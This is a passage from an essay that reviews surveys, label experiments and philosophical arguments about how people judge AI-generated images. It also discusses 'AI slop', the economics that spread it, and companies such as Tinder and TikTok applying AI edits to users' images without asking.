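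US surveys about buying show a similar spread. Gartner's *50% of Consumers Prefer Brands That Avoid Using GenAI in Consumer-Facing Content* (2026) reports that half of 1,539 consumers would prefer to do business with brands that keep generative AI out of their messages and advertising. But in a CivicScience survey mentioned by Mediastreet, only 31% said that AI in advertisements makes them less likely to choose a brand. People give up nothing by saying they prefer a brand without AI, whereas the CivicScience question comes closer to measuring whether they would act on that preference.

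### Dislike of the images and worry about AI

Americans are also uneasy about AI in general. Pew regularly asks whether the increased use of AI in daily life makes people feel more excited, more concerned, or equally both. *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (McClain and Park, 2026) reports that 52% of 3,488 adults were more concerned in June 2026 and 9% were more excited. In 2021, 37% were more concerned.

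Dislike of AI images seems to be partly separate from this worry. When Pew put the general question and the painting question to the same sample in June 2025, the age differences ran in opposite directions. Among adults under 30, 47% were more concerned than excited about AI, and 66% would like the painting less. Among those aged 65 and over, 56% were more concerned, but only 36% would like the painting less.

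Asian Americans also view AI in general differently from AI art. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 5,119 adults from February 2026, found that 41% of Asian adults expected AI to affect them positively over the next 20 years, compared with 23% of all adults. Yet in 2025, 49% of Asian adults said they would like the AI painting less, the same as the national average.

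General worry therefore can't explain all the dislike of AI images. It may explain some of it, because these figures are for whole groups. A worried 25-year-old may well be more likely than a relaxed one to like the painting less. But most people probably aren't thinking of pictures when they answer the general question. When Gottfried and colleagues asked what type of AI first came to mind, 29% mentioned chatbots and only 7% mentioned images or videos.

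### Why young Americans object most

Young Americans use AI more than older Americans do, and they also object more to AI images. In the February survey, 66% of adults under 30 used chatbots, as did 61% of those aged 30 to 49 and 23% of those aged 65 and over.

People can use AI for one purpose and dislike it for another without contradicting themselves. In an August 2025 Goldman Sachs survey, also reported by Mediastreet, 54% of Gen Z respondents preferred no AI involvement in creative work, but only 13% felt that way about shopping.

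Several explanations for the age gap are plausible, but the evidence for them is uneven. The most obvious is fear of losing work. McClain and Park found that 73% of adults under 30 expect AI to reduce the number of jobs over the next 20 years, up from 61% in 2024. But 74% of people aged 30 to 49 and 72% of those aged 50 to 64 expect the same, so this belief alone can't explain the age gap. The prospect of fewer jobs may matter more to people starting their careers, but that is conjecture.

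In Washington State University's *WSU 2024 Report on Ethical Marketing* (2025), 49% of millennials were comfortable with marketers using AI, compared with about a third of Gen Z. Similar shares of both groups had come across AI-generated content in marketing (55% of millennials and 57% of Gen Z), so exposure alone doesn't explain the difference either.

The idea that young people see AI as a threat to creativity has better support. Among adults under 30 in Gottfried and colleagues' survey, 25% said chatbots help their own creativity and 20% said chatbots hurt it, a nearly even split. Older groups were clearly more positive. People who suspect that AI is making them less creative have a reason to think less of a painting made with it, but the survey didn't test that connection, and it asked about chatbots.

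Young people may also think the results are bad. Gartner's *49% of U.S. Consumers Say GenAI Has Made Content Quality Worse* (2026) reports a higher share, 57%, among younger consumers. This is weak evidence, because Gartner surveyed only 307 people and its younger consumers included millennials, who are often the generation most favourable to AI advertisements.

Beet.TV's *Gen AI Ads* (2026) quotes the explanation that young people are so used to social media that they quickly go there to complain. That could make their objections more visible, but it doesn't explain why they object. Among young people, disapproving of AI images may also have become a matter of good taste, like wearing certain clothes, but none of these surveys tested that.

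Young people's greater hostility to AI images may be partly specific to the United States. Across the seven countries YouGov surveyed, 48% of people aged 25 to 34 and 45% of those aged 18 to 24 were excited about a future with more generative AI, compared with 31% of those aged 55 and over, though that question was not about images. In the British poll on AI actors, young people did object more, but only by 83% to 74%. Even in the United States, negative views don't decline steadily with age. In Gallup's survey, people aged 45 to 59 were the least negative about AI advertisements, at 38%, compared with 46% of those aged 60 and over.

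### What the answers leave out

Nearly all these questions are hypothetical. Pew's respondents had to imagine liking a painting and then learning that AI made it, and predict how they would react. People can get this wrong, particularly when judging whether a fact that sounds important in a survey would still bother them in front of a picture they enjoy. Their answers are stated preferences, and their behaviour may differ. Quinnipiac University (2026) found that the share of Americans who use AI to create images rose from 16% in April 2025 to 24% in March 2026. Some of these users may well be people who would like the painting less.

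Respondents may also give the answer that makes them look good. *Half of adults admit they would publish work created mainly by AI* (Cawley, August 2026) reports a survey by the AI vendor Use.AI in which half of adults said they would publish such work without disclosing it, even though they thought other people should disclose. This is a reason for caution about the 86% in YouGov's seven-country survey who said it was important to label AI-created content. They may sincerely want to be told about other people's AI images and still not disclose their own. It is harder to tell how the wish to look good affects answers to the painting question, because an art student might exaggerate her disapproval while an engineer might understate his to avoid seeming prejudiced against a machine.

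The people who answer polls may be unusual too. Pew's methods are careful, but its overall response rate in February 2026 was 3% after accounting for everyone who declined to join its panel, dropped out or skipped the survey. Pew adjusts its results to match the population on characteristics such as age, sex and education, but this can't fully correct the results if people who like answering questions have different attitudes from people of the same age and education who don't.

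Most importantly, the respondents were shown no pictures and had to rely on the AI images they remembered. In Gallup's survey, 79% said they had seen advertisements in the past 30 days that looked AI-made, but people often misjudge whether an image is AI-made. Das reports in *People spot AI-generated images from recent models 54% of the time* that US adults identified about 71% of images from early Midjourney models but only 54% of those from models released since 2025. As with the viral menus, people probably notice mainly the worst AI advertisements, and they may mistake some real photographs for AI. Someone who tells a pollster that she dislikes AI advertisements may be thinking of ones with obvious errors, such as a person with six fingers, and may have liked other generated images without recognizing them as AI.

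## How the same picture is judged with and without an AI label

Psychologists can go further than pollsters by showing people a picture and changing only what the caption says about who made it. These label experiments directly measure how the label affects people's judgment of the picture.

### One experiment from start to finish

Bellaiche, Shahi and colleagues ran a typical label experiment in *Humans versus AI* (2023). They chose 30 paintings they considered good, all from Artbreeder, a website that generates art. Half showed recognisable figures or objects and half were abstract. They recruited 150 people online and discarded the answers of one who gave the same response throughout.

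Each participant saw all 30 paintings in random order, each labeled "human-created" or "AI-created". The researchers assigned the labels at random for each participant, so the same painting could have different labels for different people. AI had made all 30, so any higher ratings for paintings labeled "human-created" couldn't be because humans had made better paintings. Participants rated each painting from 1 to 5 on how much they liked it, how beautiful it was, how profound or meaningful it was, and how much money it would be worth. They also had to say which label they had just seen, and the researchers dropped the 113 of 4,470 viewings in which the participant got this wrong.

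The human label led to higher ratings on all four questions, but by very different margins. To compare such margins, researchers use an effect size, usually Cohen's d:

d = (average with human label − average with AI label) / standard deviation

The standard deviation measures how widely scores spread around their average. Suppose the average score for the harbour watercolour from earlier drops from 7 to 6 when the club adds the AI card, and visitors' scores have a standard deviation of 2. Then d is 1 divided by 2, or 0.5. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 a moderate one and 0.8 a large one.

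| Question | Effect size d | How often the human-labelled score would be higher | Gap in a second study, in points on the 1–5 scale |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Liking | 0.17 | 55% | 0.24 |
| Beauty | 0.22 | 56% | 0.23 |
| Profundity | 0.47 | 63% | 0.37 |
| Money worth | 0.61 | 67% | 0.52 |

The percentages express d as the chance that a randomly chosen participant's average score for human-labelled paintings is higher than a different participant's average for AI-labelled ones. If the label made no difference, that chance would be 50%. With an effect of 0.17, it would be about 55%, assuming the scores follow a bell curve. The last column comes from a repeat of the experiment with the same paintings and 148 new participants.

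The label had little effect on how much people liked a painting, but a good deal more on how deep they found it and what they thought it was worth. The summary "people dislike art when they learn AI made it" therefore describes the weakest of the four results.

An experiment that only compares an AI label with a human label can't show whether the AI label lowers ratings or the human label raises them. *Creativity and aesthetic evaluation of AI-generated artworks*, a 2025 review, describes a common alternative that includes a blind test.

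### Better pictures, same effect

Artbreeder's paintings are old for this technology, and the label effect might fade as generators improve. Wang, Cao and colleagues (2026) tested much newer pictures in *Where does the bias begin*. They generated 200 paintings with Google's Gemini 3 Pro Image, paired each with a human painting, and showed the pairs to more than 240 people, whose pay depended on spotting the AI one. They kept 94 AI paintings that people couldn't reliably pick out.

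In the main experiment, 65 participants looked at pairs of these paintings, one labelled as AI work and the other as human work. They rated paintings an average of 4.87 out of 7 with the AI label and 5.29 with the human label. Every painting appeared equally often under both labels, so the gap of 0.42 points can't be due to strange hands or smeared textures.

Both teams probably found larger effects than people would show in ordinary life, where someone walking past a poster may never wonder who made it. Bellaiche and colleagues quizzed participants about the label after every painting. Wang and colleagues put the two labels side by side, which they acknowledge likely widened the gap.

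### What the experiments show together

Alwin de Rooij's meta-analysis, *Bias Against Artificial Intelligence in Visual Art* (2025), statistically combined the results of many such experiments. AI labels had small negative effects on sensory judgements, such as how colourful or bright a picture looks (six studies, 16 effect sizes), and on feelings and preferences, such as liking and awe (27 studies, 94 effect sizes). They had a moderate negative effect on judgements of meaning, which include creativity, profundity and skill (26 studies, 49 effect sizes). One study can supply several effect sizes, as Bellaiche and colleagues did with their four questions, and their results fit the same pattern.

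De Rooij also concluded that the bias probably doesn't appear consistently wherever people know that AI was involved. Results varied between studies by more than chance would explain, even after de Rooij accounted for known differences between the studies. *Bias against AI art is so deep it changes how viewers perceive* (Dolan, 2026) reports that the bias was stronger in online experiments than in those in laboratories or galleries, and that it nearly disappeared in some settings.

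The bias against AI-labelled art was smaller for pictures of recognisable things than for abstract art when people judged meaning, but larger in their emotional responses. Individual experiments disagree about the effect of style. Wang and colleagues found about the same gap in liking for both styles, while Bellaiche and colleagues' first study found that the human label helped recognisable pictures more than abstract ones.

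Age is the most surprising factor. The bias was stronger among older participants, yet in Pew's survey young people were the most likely to say they would like a painting less after learning that AI made it. Young people may object to AI art on principle but be less affected by a label when they are looking at a picture. Their opinions may also have hardened since September 2024, the publication cutoff for the experiments de Rooij included. The age difference could also partly reflect a difference between laboratory and online studies, because university laboratories tend to recruit students while websites attract a wider range of ages. Bellaiche and colleagues, who could compare people of different ages within a single experiment, found no clear link between age and the label effect.

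De Rooij told Dolan that resistance to AI art may be temporary, like the early hostility to photography. The variation between studies is consistent with this but doesn't show that the bias is shrinking. De Rooij also pointed out that many experiments presented AI as an artist working alone, whereas artists usually use it as a tool or material. Those experiments may have provoked a stronger reaction than a realistic description would. De Rooij has funding to repeat the tests in galleries and museums.

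### Why the label changes the judgement

People often treat effort as a sign of quality, and they assume that machine-made pictures take little of it. In Bellaiche and colleagues' second study, participants thought that paintings labelled as human-made had taken more effort and time. They also reported more emotion, personal meaning and story in them. When the researchers controlled for these impressions, the human label's advantage in liking disappeared for most paintings and remained only for those that participants thought had taken the most effort. This fits the idea that the label works by changing what people believe about how a picture was made. But the same people gave all the ratings in one sitting, and someone who likes a painting may rate it highly on everything.

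Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Will people embrace AI art*, tried to change beliefs about effort directly. They invented a program called SuperPainter and told 60 Chinese students that a company had spent four years and 500 million yuan developing it, and that it needed 30 to 40 minutes for each picture. The students rated paintings labelled as the work of human artists, ordinary AI or SuperPainter. They judged the paintings labelled SuperPainter more creative, more refined and of higher aesthetic value than those labelled ordinary AI, though still below those labelled human. They didn't like the SuperPainter paintings any more than the ordinary AI ones. The description also made SuperPainter sound like a better product, so the students may have been responding to its supposed quality as much as to its effort.

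Stories seem to help pictures labelled as AI in particular. In Bellaiche and colleagues' second study, people tended to like a painting more when they could imagine a story for it, whichever label it had, but the link was stronger under the AI label. Wang and colleagues tested something similar by adding a description of about 30 words to each painting. One described a figure alone in a snowy forest and suggested that the greys might evoke stillness or longing. Without descriptions, paintings labelled as human-made were rated 0.40 points higher out of 7 than those labelled as AI. With descriptions, the gap shrank to 0.12, mainly because people liked the AI-labelled paintings more.

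Awe may also be part of the explanation. *Defending humankind*, a 2023 paper by Millet and colleagues, reports four experiments with 1,708 participants in total. People found the same work less creative when it had an AI label, and so felt less awe at it. The team attributes this to a threat to the belief that only humans can be creative. PsyPost's *Artworks are perceived as less creative and aesthetically valuable* (2023) describes the best evidence for this, which comes from the third experiment. The researchers measured how strongly each participant held that belief, and only those who held it strongly felt less awe at the AI-labelled painting.

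Fear of being replaced might strengthen the bias against AI-labelled pictures, but the evidence is hard to interpret. Zhang and colleagues asked 120 students to choose between paintings labelled as the work of a company's employees and paintings labelled as AI's. Half the students read that the company wanted AI to assist its artists, and the other half read that it might cut the number of artists if the AI did well. The second group chose the AI-labelled paintings less often. Zhang and colleagues take this as evidence that a sense of threat increases the bias. But students in that group had good reason to think that choosing the AI's paintings could lead to an artist losing a job, and some may have chosen the employees' paintings to protect them, whichever paintings they preferred.

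The same team found that the label had no clear effect on ratings of scientific ideas. They asked 102 students to rate proposed uses for new materials, such as a clear, flexible resin for preserving flowers. Students who saw AI and human labels rated the two kinds about equally for novelty and usefulness. This suggests that the label effect in art isn't just a general dislike of AI. A usefulness rating depends on whether the resin would work, not on the maker's feelings.

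The effect also seems to take time to develop. Wang and colleagues had one group of students look at each painting for half a second while remembering a four-digit number, then rate it on first impression. The gap between the labels was only 0.11 points. Another group looked for at least five seconds and was told to consider the painting's "intended creative meaning", and their gap was 0.45 points. The instruction may account for part of this, since it probably reminded people that a program may have no intentions. Still, the result doesn't fit well with the idea that people feel instant revulsion at anything labelled AI. Bara's test of automatic reactions, described earlier, showed no strong revulsion either.

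Dolese (2026), in *Beyond ethics and aesthetics*, offers a theory that connects many of these findings. In this theory, people treat a work of art as a record of what somebody did, and try to work out the effort, intention and insight behind it. An AI label makes this harder, so they value the work less even if they can see that it is attractive. The theory would explain why the label affects judgements of meaning more than judgements of beauty, but the paper presents no new experiment.

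### When nobody says who made the picture

Most pictures online carry no reliable label, so people have to guess whether AI made them. The largest body of evidence on how people judge unlabelled pictures is the AI Art Turing Test, which the blogger Scott Alexander posted on Astral Codex Ten in autumn 2024. It contained 24 well-regarded human works, from fifteenth-century panel paintings to digital illustrations, and 26 generated pictures supplied by people who make AI art. Visitors decided whether a human or AI had made each picture, then named their favourite.

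Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *Beauty Is Human*, analysed the answers of all 11,123 participants. The median score for telling AI pictures from human ones was 60%, compared with 50% for guessing. Participants mistook 42% of the AI pictures for human work and recognised only 63% of the human ones.

The main finding concerns favourites. Of the 9,152 people who named a favourite and had also judged its origin, 76.6% believed a human had made it. Only 54.6% of other respondents believed this of the same pictures. Some people call more pictures human than others do, and some pictures look more human to everybody, so Chen and colleagues used a model that separates these influences:

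chance of answering "human" = this person's general tendency + how human this picture looks to people in general + 22.1 percentage points if it is this person's favourite

The 22.1-point gap was almost the same whether the favourite was AI-made (21.8) or human-made (22.4). It varied from picture to picture but was positive for all 50. For example, 96% of respondents who chose *Paris Scene*, a generated picture, as their favourite thought a human had made it, compared with 83% of other respondents.

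People's opinions of AI art affected their choices less than one might expect. Among those with the lowest opinion of it "on an artistic level", 47% chose an AI-made favourite, compared with 60% of those with the highest opinion. Since 52% of the pictures were AI-made, the group with the lowest opinion chose them only slightly less often than if they had picked at random.

The most hostile group was the most accurate of the five opinion groups on the test, with 63.9% correct. But of those in the group who chose an AI-made favourite, 80% thought a human had made it, compared with 56% in the most favourable group. This was partly because they chose AI pictures that looked human-made to most people. They were also more likely than AI art's admirers to judge the same pictures human-made. Overall, 37% of the most hostile group named an AI-made favourite and believed it was human work.

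### Which comes first, the liking or the guess

Chen and colleagues consider several explanations for the link between liking a picture and believing that a human made it. People may enjoy a picture more because they think a human made it, as in the label experiments. The link was strongest among those most hostile to AI art (24.8 points) and weakest among its greatest admirers (16.6 points), which supports this explanation. Respondents also named their favourite after judging all the pictures, so they could have chosen it from those they had already judged human.

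How people judge a picture could also affect who they think made it, if they assume that a picture which moves them must have had a human maker. Chen and colleagues call this the "beauty-is-human" inference. Some respondents came close to stating it, writing that a picture "seems to have artistic vision", but few of the written explanations mentioned such qualities. Better support comes from Chen and colleagues' reanalysis of an older experiment with poems, in which 230 people rated each poem before guessing who wrote it. Each extra point out of 7 for quality made them 11.5 percentage points more likely to say that a human had. This misled them badly, because on average they rated the AI's poems higher.

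Sensing a definite intention in a picture could also lead a viewer both to like it more and to think a person made it. Recognising famous paintings can't explain much of why the two answers are linked, since the link was just as strong among the 4,704 people who had seen none of the pictures before. Some respondents may have wanted their answers to agree, which Chen and colleagues can't rule out. They say that separating the explanations would take an experiment that changes people's enjoyment or beliefs while keeping the picture the same.

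The test has other limits. The respondents were readers of one blog who chose to take a 50-picture quiz, and were probably more interested in AI than most people. Alexander had removed AI pictures with obvious defects, so the results are weak evidence about the average flyer or menu. Respondents gave their opinion of AI art after the test, and the pictures may have influenced it. The AI pictures came from 2024 generators.

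Even so, the test is strong evidence against the common claim that AI art is always ugly or lifeless and that people who care about art can tell. The picture most often chosen as a favourite, *Riverside Cafe*, was AI-made. *Judging AI-generated paintings* describes another experiment without labels, in which viewers told AI paintings from human ones better than chance but still preferred the AI ones.

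### Whether the label effect is a prejudice

A defender of AI art could use these findings to accuse the critics of prejudice. The defender could argue that people judge the same picture differently once they see the label, and that this is unfair because only the picture should count.

The evidence from label experiments for the first two steps is about as strong as evidence in psychology gets. The last premise, that only the picture should count, is a claim about what makes art valuable, which no experiment can prove. The philosopher Hyde describes it as an assumption of classic aesthetics, which held that a work's artistic value lies entirely in its aesthetic value, and that its aesthetic value depends on aesthetic properties such as how it looks.

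Bellaiche and colleagues mention that people prefer a wine when they are falsely told it is expensive, and prefer a painting labelled as an original to an identical one labelled as a forgery. The first preference looks like a mistake, because the price doesn't change the taste. The second is much harder to dismiss as a mistake. The question is whether the effect of an AI label is more like that of the wine's price or the forgery label.

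In 1937 the art historian Abraham Bredius hailed a newly discovered painting of Christ at Emmaus as a masterpiece by Vermeer. In 1945 Han van Meegeren confessed that he had painted it. His confession didn't change the canvas, yet few people would say that the museum that had bought it had no reason to care. According to *Is a forgery worth less than an authentic work of art* (Neil, 2014), the critic Blake Gopnik accepts that forgery is an economic crime but doubts that it is always an artistic one. If only the look of a painting matters, Gopnik is right, and Bredius had no reason to be embarrassed about his praise.

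In *Artistic Crimes*, the philosopher Denis Dutton explains why he did. Dutton saw every work of art as the result of a performance, something a person achieved under particular conditions. In one of his examples, a listener praises a pianist's speed on a recording, then learns that the pianist played at practice tempo and engineers sped up the tape. The sound is unchanged, but the listener was admiring an achievement that never took place. Similarly, Bredius thought he was looking at what Vermeer had achieved in the seventeenth century.

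Irvin (2007) adds in *Forgery and the Corruption of Aesthetic Understanding* that undetected forgeries do wider damage because people learn how to look at art from the works they believe to be genuine. Someone who unknowingly studied Sorolla from AI-generated beach scenes would form false ideas about how he painted.

If Dutton is right, the hostile respondents in the AI Art Turing Test weren't hypocrites. They admired what they took to be a person's achievement, and could consistently admire it less on learning that AI had made it. But an honestly labeled AI picture isn't a forgery, since nobody is lying about where it came from. Under Dutton's argument, viewers can still ask what somebody achieved in making it, but the argument doesn't show that the person achieved nothing.

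Arthur Danto attacked the same premise in *The Transfiguration of the Commonplace* (1981) by imagining an exhibition of plain red canvases that look identical. One depicts the Red Sea after the Israelites have crossed it and the Egyptians have drowned. Another is a witty Moscow landscape called "Red Square", and another is only a thing with red paint on it, not art. If Danto is right, viewers need to know something about where a picture came from before they can say what it means. De Rooij also found the largest label effect in judgements of meaning. Danto's example shows that identical objects can differ as art, but not that the AI-made one must be worse, because a person can use a generated picture to say something too.

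In *Why A.I. Isn't Going to Make Art* (*The New Yorker*, 2024), the science fiction writer Ted Chiang argues that art results from making a great many choices. Someone who writes a 10,000-word story makes something like 10,000 choices, while someone who types a 100-word prompt makes about 100, and the program fills in the rest. On this view, a viewer who finds an AI-labelled painting less profound is making a reasonable guess about how much thought went into it.

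The strength of Chiang's argument depends on how a person uses the generator. Chiang mentions the film director Bennett Miller, who generated more than 100,000 images with DALL-E 2 to arrive at 20 for an exhibition. Dolese argues that skilled prompting takes effort and judgement, although viewers seldom see it. An "AI-created" label alone doesn't distinguish the pictures Miller spent months selecting from one that somebody made in ten seconds. People who mark both down equally are relying on a stereotype, even if it is often accurate. Béchard and Kreiman's survey suggests that many people would make the distinction if they had the information.

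These arguments also can't justify every part of the label effect. Who made a picture may affect its meaning or value, but not its brightness. Yet De Rooij found that AI labels lower ratings of colour and brightness, which is the best evidence that some of the label effect is bias. This drop in ratings is small and comes from only six studies. It also may not mean that people see duller colours, since participants who feel let down by a label may just give lower marks for everything.

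Wang and colleagues wrote their descriptions with GPT-4 and removed anything that hinted at a maker. A sentence about snow and distant lights gives no evidence that anybody chose the snow, yet it removed most of the gap in liking. This result fits poorly with the idea that viewers carefully weigh human choices. Many participants may have marked the AI-labelled paintings down because they had assumed there was nothing in them to find and had stopped looking.

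Zhang and colleagues call the effect a bias throughout their paper but acknowledge at the end that it could also be a rational defence of human creativity. It is probably some of both. The larger effects, on profundity and monetary worth, concern qualities that can reasonably depend on who made a picture and how, so a collector who pays less for a generated harbour scene isn't necessarily biased. The smaller effects, on beauty and colour, are harder to justify on those grounds.

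Dutton's and Chiang's arguments also apply mainly to pictures that people look at as art. Hardly anyone admires the artist's achievement in a stock picture of a brick wall. A reader who minds that AI made it needs another reason, such as the harm to artists. Wang and colleagues accept that such ethical objections can be legitimate and aren't failures to appreciate a picture. But they concern how a company behaved, and a reader can't tell from the words "made with AI" whether that company licensed the pictures it trained on.

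## AI slop and the rules made against it

Many people who complain about AI images say that there is too much "slop", not that anyone cheated them. In 2025, the Cambridge Dictionary added a definition of slop as online content of very low quality, especially when AI creates it. Low quality alone is a poor test, because a lot of slop is technically polished and people make plenty of bad pictures without AI.

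Kommers, Duede and colleagues (2026), in *Why Slop Matters*, give a fuller description. They doubt that anyone can draw an exact line around slop, so they list three properties that typical examples share:

- Superficial competence: the picture looks as if it took skill, but it lacks substance, craft or anything its maker wanted to say.
- Asymmetric effort: the maker typed an easy prompt and did little of the work that the picture would have needed without AI.
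- Mass producibility: the picture belongs to a system that can produce and distribute endless similar ones to a large audience.

A picture can have these properties to different degrees, so some pictures are more typical slop than others.

### Three test cases

Suppose a man generates a photorealistic picture of his grandmother riding a shark and sends it to the family chat. It took him a minute, so the effort is asymmetric, but he meant something by it, and eight relatives get the joke. Whether the picture is mass-producible is debatable. Kommers and colleagues count personalised pictures as mass-producible, since a program can make one for every grandmother, whereas people who complain about slop usually mean pictures from strangers. The picture is at most a borderline case of slop. It would be a more typical one if he posted a new version to a public page every hour.

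A contributor to a stock library might generate 500 pictures of smiling office workers in an afternoon, with no deformed hands or misspelled signs. The set would still be slop because it has all three properties. Better generators make this kind of slop easier to produce.

The third picture is a real example, an AI-generated image by Johnny Sheridan, a recent art graduate whose work a Belfast gallery exhibited in the summer of 2026. The picture, which illustrates *Everyone in this AI art row has a point* (May, 2026), shows a green-haired woman in a yellow jumpsuit lying in a foam-lined box labelled "Galatea", after the statue in Greek myth whose sculptor fell in love with it. A man looks down at her while a bulldog sleeps on the sofa. Sheridan says the images deal with misogyny, lost jobs and fears about the end of humanity, according to Digital Camera World's *It took far more than pressing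 a button*. If his account is accurate, he put some effort into the images and meant them to express something, so they are not typical slop, though they could still be bad art.

Ordinary users apply the word more loosely. *Defective, Amplified, Contested* (Li and Banks, 2026) analysed 516 Reddit posts and comments containing the phrase "AI slop", many of them about videos. Visible faults, such as merged bodies and garbled signs, were the most common complaint, with 108 mentions, but there were also 35 objections to the material's AI origin. One person praised the message of a picture about accepting trans children but wanted a human artist to redraw it. By that standard, Sheridan's images are slop regardless of how long they took to make.

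### Spam, kitsch and deception

Slop overlaps with three older nuisances, including spam. Spam is unwanted material distributed in bulk, usually to sell something, and a person may have written all of it. The Star's *Reddit is cracking down on AI marketing slop with its own AI* (2026) describes marketers who plant comments on Reddit, hoping chatbots will repeat them as genuine opinion. Such comments are spam, but carefully written ones aren't slop. The grandmother on the shark, which isn't spam, could still be slop.

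Kitsch is tacky, sentimental art that follows a formula. It needn't involve asymmetric effort, since a painter of cottages at sunset may spend days on each canvas. Deception requires a false belief. The "Shrimp Jesus" pictures that spread on Facebook are among the best-known examples of slop, but presumably few viewers took them for photographs. A fake photograph of a flood can be both slop and deception.

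### Whether most culture was always slop

The art curator Francesco D'Isa objects to the idea of AI slop in an essay for The Philosophical Salon. "The majority of human production has always been slop", D'Isa writes, and the works in museums are the few that survived. Roman workshops made standard marble copies of Greek statues to decorate villas and baths. Painters in Venice and Rome sold the same views again and again to rich travellers, and few painted as well as Canaletto. In the nineteenth century, cheap colour prints brought sentimental children, angels and pets into middle-class homes. D'Isa concludes that most AI pictures are mediocre because most human ideas are, and that critics apply a double standard when they call a cliché "convention" if a person made it and "corruption" if a machine did.

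Kommers and colleagues add that critics have been wrong about this kind of work before. In 1939 Clement Greenberg dismissed Norman Rockwell's illustrations as kitsch, but there is now a museum devoted to Rockwell.

Pepi, in *Toward Slop Materialism*, replies that this argument looks only at finished products. Old sitcoms and penny dreadfuls resembled slop because they were quick and plentiful, but Pepi thinks the important difference is how they were made. This reply will convince people who already value art as a record of somebody's work. D'Isa could answer that a Roman sculptor carving his fortieth statue of Aphrodite wasn't expressing much either.

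AI slop's low cost is a better reason to treat it as new. The carver's employer had to buy marble and pay for weeks of labour, and wouldn't have done so without a likely buyer. D'Isa grants that AI speeds up an old pattern of overproduction but treats the speed as a minor point, though it may be what matters most to someone scrolling through a feed. D'Isa's history refutes the claim that machines introduced mediocrity, but it doesn't address the complaint that there is now too much of it to avoid.

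D'Isa's argument is stronger against people who call every AI picture slop. In Scientific American, Béchard points out that early users of the word, including Willison, said explicitly that not all AI content is slop.

### Why it spreads

Slop is abundant partly because some people want it, even if it has little value. Kommers and colleagues argue that people want more content than humans can supply, especially content for very small audiences. Perhaps 12 people would enjoy a picture of a corgi playing the bagpipes outside their local town hall. No illustrator could make a living from so few people, but a generator can produce the picture for almost nothing.

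Low costs also suit people who post for money. Their incentive is roughly

expected profit per picture = chance of going viral × payment for a viral post − cost of the picture

Suppose someone pays $20 a month for an image generator and posts 500 pictures in that month, at 4 cents each. If a viral post earns $50, the poster breaks even if one picture in 1,250 goes viral. An illustrator who needs $60 for the time spent on a drawing would lose money even if every drawing went viral. The poster can therefore afford to have nearly every picture fail, and the failed pictures still appear in other people's feeds.

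Posters can also use AI to come up with ideas for the pictures. One Kenyan creator described asking ChatGPT to write ten prompts for pictures of Jesus that would do well on Facebook, then pasting them into Midjourney.

A medical student in India reported much larger earnings. He used AI to create an American woman called Emily Hart, advertised her on social media, and said he made thousands of dollars a month from pictures of her on Fanvue, a subscription site. His first attempt to go viral failed, so he gave Hart conservative political opinions to attract American men. When he tried a progressive version, people quickly dismissed it as AI slop. If he made at least $2,000 a month and used a $20 subscription like ChatGPT's, the tool cost him no more than 1% of his income. That leaves out his time, the site's commission and any other software. The earnings are his own claim, and journalists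 have little reason to write about the many people who presumably tried the same thing and earned nothing.

Some platforms pay for popular posts. Li and Banks report that TikTok's rewards programme, as of August 2026, depended mainly on virality, with a threshold of 100,000 views in 30 days. Dupré (2026), in *Shameless Scammers Are Cashing in by Posting Fake, AI-Altered Paparazzi Shots*, describes X accounts that can earn money similarly. On 2 November, one of them posted pictures of the singer Miley Cyrus looking dangerously thin. In a post a week later, it made her look several sizes larger by putting her face on an old photograph of the actress Lena Dunham, and asked how her body had changed so fast.

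Feeds that rank posts by engagement help spread slop by showing people more of whatever they like, share or comment on. A Facebook executive quoted by Li and Banks said the site treats slop the same as content made by people. The recommendation system may be unable to distinguish shares that mock a picture from shares that admire it, and fake accounts can inflate engagement counts. Cybernetic Forests' *Slop Infrastructures 5 & 6* argues that engagement also explains the look of slop, because generators imitate pictures that feeds had selected over more than a decade for getting reactions.

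### Liking to make them and hating to see them

Image generators can be popular even if nobody wants to see other people's AI images, so their popularity doesn't refute that complaint. A man may enjoy spending an evening making twenty pictures of his cat as a Roman emperor. If he posts them all and a thousand strangers would each rather have seen something else, he has slightly inconvenienced many people for his own pleasure. Those strangers may keep AI pictures of their own without being hypocrites, just as people who enjoy singing karaoke may dread listening to others.

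This version of the charge is consistent with both the popularity of the tools and the hostility to AI images in polls, but it can't be true of everyone. In Li and Banks's sample, 68 of the 516 posts and comments expressed enjoyment, which was sometimes guilty. One user said of some AI-generated cats, "This is the AI slop that I want." A share of about 13% is notable for a search that looked for an insult, but it is weak evidence about viewers in general, because people who enjoy a picture have less reason to call it slop.

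The users who wanted less slop often felt powerless. Some said it kept coming back even after they had clicked "not interested" hundreds of times or erased a decade of viewing history. Li and Banks didn't test the buttons to check these accounts.

### Pictures that companies added unasked

In 2026 companies went further and generated pictures on behalf of people who hadn't asked for them. Foley (2026) collected complaints about three of these companies in *From Tinder and Reddit to Amazon*.

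In March, the dating app Tinder announced Photo Enhance, a tool it said would help users present their "most authentic self". According to Global Dating Insights' *Tinder Pauses AI Photo Enhancement Feature After Consent Issues*, the app applied it automatically to some users' existing profile photos. One of them, Jeni Rubin, opened the app after a month away and found her face altered. "Those are not my teeth," she told an interviewer. Star Observer's *Tinder Is Using AI to Quietly ‘Fix’ Your Photos* reports that its writer found the setting already switched on and one photo changed. *When AI Tries to Improve Us* reports that the tool altered smiles, skin tones and hairlines. Tinder paused the rollout after such complaints, according to Global Dating Insights.

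A game developer complained on Reddit that ads for their game contained fake AI screenshots. The game publisher Finji had made a similar accusation against TikTok in February. Engadget's *Tunic publisher claims TikTok ran 'racist, sexist' AI ads* reports that Finji learned from its followers that one of its ads showed an altered, sexualised version of a character. Finji said it had turned off TikTok's AI options.

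On 3 June, Amazon announced AI-generated pictures in the search results of its American app, according to Nova Data, which advises Amazon sellers. Someone who describes a garment by its colour and pattern may see invented clothes that no seller has listed. The pictures might help a shopper who can't find the right words, but they can also make a shopper want a coat that doesn't exist. A month later, in response to New York's new law, Amazon began requiring sellers to label pictures of AI-generated people, according to IADS's *Amazon cracks down on use of AI images by sellers* (2026).

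404 Media's *Instagram Begins Randomly Showing Users AI-Generated Images of Themselves* describes an earlier experiment on Instagram, in which a user who had edited a selfie with Meta's AI later found a slideshow in their feed showing them in "an endless maze of mirrors".

These complaints are mainly about consent, so better pictures wouldn't fully resolve them. More convincing teeth might have bothered Rubin less, but her matches would have been more likely to think they were real. Customers could blame the developer and Finji for pictures neither had approved. We can't tell from a few published complaints how many users objected, because users who liked their new lighting had no reason to contact a journalist.

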